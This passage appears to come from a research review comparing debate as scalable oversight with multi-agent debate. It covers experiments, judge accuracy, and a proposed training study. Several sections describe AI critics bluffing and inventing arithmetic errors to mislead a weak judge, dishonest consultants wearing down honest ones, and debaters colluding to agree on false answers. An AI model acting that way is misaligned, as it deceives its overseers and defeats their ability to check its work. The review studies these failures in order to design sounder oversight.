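|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
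| Judge after a debate | 49.2 |
| Judge after reading two independent consultants | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| The stronger consultant, with no judge | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions. Its average gain over debate was 21.3 points with GLM and Kimi but 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude. Debate performed very poorly, given that one of the two answers was always right and a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%.

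The last row of the table could mean that cooperating consultants simply defer to the stronger one. To test this, Jiang and colleagues drew a sample in which each consultant was right about half the time. Averaged over the same conditions, disagreement resolution scored 58.8% on this sample and debate 42.4%. Always following the same consultant would have scored about 50%, so disagreement resolution did favor right answers. Part of that gain may come from a second look at the question, because no comparison condition let a consultant revise its answer alone.

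Cooperation could also make judges less accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set, judges scored about 57% after reading the two consultants, GPT-4o and Claude, separately, but about 38% after the consultants had resolved their disagreements. The lower score is close to the 36.4% that GPT-4o, the weaker consultant, had right at the start.

The benefit also depended on the judge's strength. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group of judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from a conflict that a weak judge can't follow.

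For the weakest judges, though, the protocol works because it leaves them little to decide. The consultants agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the consultants, and nearly all its mistakes were wrong answers that both consultants had endorsed. Jiang and colleagues count it as a strength that the results depend so little on the judge. That is a strength if the aim is a correct answer, but not if the aim is oversight, because a judge who approves whatever the models agree on is not supervising them.

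### The problem of good faith

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably. Oversight researchers can't make that assumption, because they want methods that work even when a model tries to mislead its supervisor. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the formal analyses of debate prove guarantees that hold against dishonest participants. Those guarantees depend on conditions that real debates may not meet, but prompting models to cooperate provides no such guarantee.

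Jiang and colleagues reply that a dishonest model would make debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable, but their own results suggest that disagreement resolution could be more vulnerable. Suppose a dishonest consultant never concedes, while an honest one is instructed to be open to persuasion. The honest consultant might give way, since GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves. If it does, the objection disappears from its final position, and the judge approves the agreed answer. In a debate, the honest side has to keep objecting until the end, but this helps only if the judge can use the objection, and the judges in this study mostly couldn't.

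The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues have another limitation. They changed the models' instructions but not their incentives, so they compare ways of prompting. Training can override a prompt, as it did in 2026 experiments where Kenton and colleagues told a critic to be an honest broker. But when they told a critic to mislead a weakened judge, training didn't stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors or the judge from believing it.

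It is also unclear how to reward cooperation. Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters on how much information their messages add about the right answer, but measuring that requires knowing the right answer, which a supervisor does not. Rewarding both debaters whenever the judge approves would remove that requirement, but the debaters could then agree to lie, the risk that led Irving and colleagues to reject a shared reward.

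The limited evidence from training doesn't favor softer competition. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed debates to end in a draw, and the results were no better than training with the judge alone. They also rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, which is close to the cooperative ideal, but the critic was slow to learn this task.

Competition does not make models argue in good faith, since the trained critics bluffed whenever bluffing was rewarded. For present-day models that mostly do as they are told, asking them to cooperate may well be the better way to check a document or an answer. The objection is to relying on that request as a safeguard against models that might not comply.

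### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would train copies of one model under different rewards, with the same weak judge and amount of computation. In one group, the debaters would split a fixed reward according to the judge's verdict, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. In a second group, both debaters would earn a reward when the judge approved their joint answer. In a third, they would share a reward when the judge's verdict was correct. This last reward requires known answers, so the third group would show the most that cooperation could achieve.

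Some of the models should start with a dishonest habit from earlier training, not just a dishonest prompt. Only some of the questions should come down to a step the judge can check. The researchers would hide the correct answers from the first two groups and use those answers to track the accuracy of the solutions and verdicts over a long training run.

If Chen and colleagues are right about incentives, the competitive group's verdicts should gradually become no more accurate than the judge's unaided ones, while the cooperative debaters continue to inform the judge. If the oversight researchers are right, the debaters rewarded for approval should learn to agree on whatever the judge likes, and the competitive debaters should still help the judge, at least on questions with a checkable step. On the other questions, the judge may do no better under either reward than it would alone.

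## Why the two are confused, and which conclusions do not carry over

Chen and colleagues call competition, consensus and collaboration all multi-agent debate, which allows them to rank the three on one scale. They introduce multi-agent debate as a way both to improve reasoning and to supervise models that exceed human ability, then ask why it so often loses to a single agent. Supervision is the aim of debate as oversight, but the losses to single agents are a problem for multi-agent debate. Many papers mix the two this way, although the first paper on multi-agent debate distinguished them.

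### How the difference disappeared

In 2023, Du and colleagues described the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues as "most similar to our work". They then wrote that, in contrast to their own method, the earlier proposal has people assess the debates and decide what is safe.

Yong, Li and colleagues (2025) follow this passage closely in *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*, a paper about product recommendations, but leave out the contrast. They write that Irving and colleagues "also introduced a debate procedure", then credit "these approaches" with better reasoning and factuality through communication between models. Their summary does not mention that the earlier procedure has a judge.

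Research on oversight also appears in surveys of multi-agent debate (MAD). Zhang and colleagues describe the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues as a study of "the performance of MAD systems", which improved when the models were more persuasive. The improvement was in the accuracy of a judge who had not read the story. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, cite the same experiments under multi-agent debate, as evidence that debate can expose factual errors a single model would pass on. They study how to combine many samples better than a plain vote does, so they had no particular reason to look at who was judging.

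*Elenchus* (2026), which presents a system for building knowledge bases through dialogue between a person and a model, combines the two procedures in neighboring sentences. The first describes the output of debate as "a consensus answer", and the second describes a human judge choosing between positions, which doesn't require a consensus.

Press coverage has also confused the two uses of debate. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* suggests agents reaching agreement, but the article is mostly about models trying to convince a judge. The text does distinguish the two, saying that the copies in the 2023 experiment converged on an answer "rather than convince a judge". It also reports that debate always raised accuracy in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, which is true compared with consultancy but not with direct answering.

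### Authors who keep them apart

Kenton and colleagues (2024) list the work of Du, Liang, Chan and their respective colleagues as uses of debate outside scalable oversight. They say they measure a weak judge's accuracy, instead of using a judge as strong as the debaters, because they are interested in oversight. Elasky and colleagues put "debate" in quotation marks when they mean discussion followed by a vote.

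Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) state in *MADA-RL* that they use "debate" in the "deliberative sense" of Du and colleagues, in which models show one another their answers and revise them. They contrast this with the adversarial sense, in which a judge decides. Their introduction nevertheless cites Irving and colleagues alongside Du and colleagues for the claim that debate makes answers more robust.

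Qian makes a similar mistake. The paper's introduction cites the 2024 oversight experiments among studies in which debate fails to beat a single well-prompted model or a vote over samples. But in those experiments, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone, not with a vote. Qian does separate the two uses in the review of earlier work, which says that debate serves "two related but distinct purposes" and covers the literature on each separately.

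### What makes them easy to confuse

Much of the confusion comes from the shared name. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, the survey of 141 studies, finds no widely accepted definition even for multi-agent debate alone. For example, Du and colleagues have agents arrive at a common answer, Chan and colleagues don't require consensus, and Liang and colleagues have a judge manage the exchange.

The survey includes only debates among AI systems, which is an odd boundary because it excludes a debate before a human judge but can include the same debate before a model. One approach in the survey has expert debaters defend a right and a wrong answer before a non-expert judge, which is the standard design of an oversight experiment.

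The transcripts look alike too. An agent in multi-agent debate and a debater in oversight debate could both write that the treasure chest holds 280 emeralds because twice 140 is 280. You can tell only from the rules whether a model that reads this after answering 245 should change its answer or keep defending it.

Oversight experiments look even more like multi-agent debate when they involve no training. Kenton and colleagues (2024) point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has brought the debaters to a stable state. Researchers who instead prompt existing models run an inference-time procedure and report the percentage of correct answers, much as Du and colleagues did. *RedDebate* (2025) cites Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate as a way to train models, but recommends inference-time methods because safety training has limits.

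Researchers also use models instead of human judges because models are much cheaper. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a plan that relies on a human judge, but the early experiments with model debaters used a fine-tuned version of Claude 2 as the judge. A model judge can be mistaken for one more agent. Having a judge isn't enough to identify a method as oversight, because 38.4% of the 151 approaches in the survey have one.

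Some procedures combine features of both uses of debate. Elasky and colleagues group the protocol of Liang and colleagues with that of Du and colleagues, while Pulici and colleagues group it with that of Irving and colleagues. Both groupings are reasonable because the protocol has opposing sides and a judge, but the judge isn't weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues had judges discuss a debate among themselves, which puts a multi-agent discussion inside an oversight procedure. Jiang and colleagues had strong models cooperate before a weak judge, and they describe the judge as a facilitator who doesn't need to understand and evaluate every claim.

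Hybrid designs are legitimate and don't need to be classified as one use or the other. Confusing the two uses matters when it leads people to draw a conclusion that the experiment can't support.

### "Debate loses to voting, so it fails as oversight"

The tests by Zhang and colleagues are good evidence that discussion seldom beats a majority vote. But they measure how often a group's final answer is correct and include no weaker judge, so they can't show whether debate would have helped one.

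Suppose the agents are right 90% of the time, and a weak judge is right 60% of the time alone and 75% after hearing a debate. The debate raises the judge's accuracy by 15 points, though the judge is still 15 points less accurate than a vote among the agents. A supervisor cares about the improvement over the judge answering alone, because without an answer key the supervisor doesn't know how often the agents are right or which of their answers are wrong.

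Voting also fails in the case that worries oversight researchers most, when training on human ratings has taught a model to give pleasing but false answers. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but it reinforces mistakes that the model makes most of the time. If the model gives a false answer to some question 80% of the time, a majority vote among 15 independent samples returns that answer more than 99% of the time.

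The complaint about unequal computation does apply to oversight. A judge who reads a debate benefits from more model calls than a judge who reads one answer, and part of debate's advantage may come from that. Elasky and colleagues ran preliminary tests with a second independent consultant to see whether matching the number of generated answers would close the gap. Arnesen and colleagues had already found that judges who read two independent consultants together came within two points of judges who read a debate.

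### "Debate helps a weak judge, so discussion improves answers"

*RedDebate* cites Khan and colleagues to support the idea that debate can make models' output more factual. In those experiments, though, half the debaters defended an answer the researchers knew was wrong. The debate gave the judge opposing arguments to choose between, and it neither made the debaters' output more factual nor was meant to.

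The judge improved because the debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't. The debaters learned nothing about the story from each other that they couldn't have read for themselves. If the only goal is the right answer, it is better to give the story to the model that is answering.

Agents in an ordinary multi-agent debate all read the same question, so none is given information the others lack unless the researchers split the evidence among them.

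We also can't infer from accuracy gains in multi-agent debate that debate works for oversight. Copies of ChatGPT may solve more arithmetic problems after reading one another's work, but a person may still be unable to judge which of two copies is right when one is arguing for a false answer.

### "The agents agreed, so the answer has been checked"

Agents in a multi-agent debate are asked to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that they checked anything. Du and colleagues saw agents defend a shared wrong answer by citing its consistency with the other responses. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, discussion made unanimous errors far more common.

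Yong and colleagues rely on this kind of agreement in a working product, a system that infers what users of the Dewu shopping app might like. They use multi-agent debate to "ensure the correctness of the reasoning process". Their printed prompt is the "short" one from Du and colleagues, which had led agents to agree sooner and on less accurate answers. A poor product suggestion does little harm, but relying on agreement to ensure correctness would be worrying in a medical system.

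Debate as oversight provides a better check because one participant gains by finding a flaw and the judge can test what it finds. But an opponent's silence is weak evidence that an answer is sound if the opponent couldn't find the flaw or didn't want to report it. The check can also disappear if the debaters are free to agree, as the consultants were in Jiang and colleagues' study.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* adds another safeguard by letting the judge decline to decide. A judge should stay at 50-50 unless one side has given a fully satisfactory case, even if that side argued much better. Many debates would then end without an answer, but the answers judges did give would be more trustworthy. This isn't foolproof either, since in Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters, judges who had practiced for months still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6%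 or 7% of the questions.

### "A judge as strong as the debaters tests oversight"

A judge that is as capable as the debaters and sees the same material may not need their help. Khan and colleagues used such a judge when they tested questions with nothing hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider the results more relevant to a model improving its own answers than to oversight.

An equally capable judge can still be weak if it lacks the evidence, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was when it couldn't read the article. The judge needs to be weaker on the questions in the test, and a lower leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee that. Carro and colleagues picked model judges that rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks, but five of these judges got most answers right before any debate, so they needed little help. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of the gap is limited.

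Elasky and colleagues measured the gap between debater and judge by having each model solve the tasks alone. On the visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On the programming problems, the strongest debater solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%. Debate helped in both pairings, but the puzzle result is better evidence about supervising a much stronger model.

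### What does carry over

Findings about how models react to arguments can apply to both procedures, because an agent reading another agent's answer is doing much the same thing as a model judge reading a debater's speech. Qian reviews research in which models abandon correct answers when a partner pushes back with invalid arguments. Persuasion over several turns can also change what models say about facts they know. This weakness can lead a group of agents to a wrong answer or a judge to reward the wrong debater.

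Chen and colleagues saw both effects in one set of experiments. Competitive debaters misled the judge with overconfident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed", and strong agents gave way to weaker ones in the consensus debates. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar models, greater confidence didn't stop correct minorities from giving way more often than wrong ones.

These findings may not apply to people, who gained more reliably from debate than the model judges did in the same study. Conformity among agents is therefore a reason to distrust model judges, but it is much weaker evidence about human judges.

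A finding by Elasky and colleagues may carry over in the other direction, from oversight to multi-agent debate. Their successful judges checked the critic's claims, and the same habit should also help an agent that reads another agent's solution. The large gains on logic puzzles, where solutions were easy to check, fit this idea but don't prove it.

### Five questions for any paper on debate

A reader can usually tell what a paper is evidence for by asking who decides the answer, whether the decider is weaker than the debaters, what earns a reward, what debate is compared with, and whether any model is trained. These questions are more reliable than the paper's title or its use of the word "debate".

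*MADA-RL* is a useful test because it has critics and reinforcement learning, which might suggest oversight. Pulici and colleagues trained three generators and three critics from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The generators answer a mathematics problem, and the critics read those answers and write their own. Training then reinforces or discourages a critic's answer according to

2(*R* − *a*) + *ℓ*,

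where *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *a* is the share of generators that were right, and *ℓ* is a smaller term that favors short answers. Leaving length aside, a critic scores 1.33 for a correct answer when only one of the three generators was right, and 0 when all three were. A wrong answer costs it 0.67 in the first case and 2 in the second. The critic therefore gains most by correcting the others' mistakes and loses most by spoiling a unanimous right answer.

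The table applies the questions to this study, to the 2026 experiments on debate training, and to the comparison of competition and cooperation.

| | Pulici and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Nobody; the score is the critics' average accuracy | A judge model | A judge model, in the competitive and collaborative versions |
| Is the decider weaker? | There is no separate decider | Yes | Not clearly; it is the same model as the first debater |
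| What earns a reward? | Correct answers, especially where the generators failed | A favorable verdict from the judge | Nothing; prompts tell the debaters what to aim for |
| What is the comparison? | Other trained versions of the same small model | Training with the judge alone | Single agents, votes and rival protocols |
| Is anything trained? | The generators and critics | The solver and critic, but not the judge | No |

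*MADA-RL* adds training to multi-agent debate. It raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%, although two versions of the model trained on much more data reached 43.1% and 44.3%. The training rewards come from known answers, not from a supervisor who can't check the work, so the method's success doesn't show that such a supervisor could oversee the models.

The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues are a test of oversight on every row, and known answers played no part in the rewards.

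The study by Chen and colleagues falls between the two uses. They chose the task of finding mistakes in another model's response partly because a supervisor needs it done. But the study involves no training and takes its judge from the same group of models as the debaters, so its results mainly show which instructions help current models find errors together. To test oversight, they could keep the task and give the verdict to a model that does clearly worse on it when working alone.
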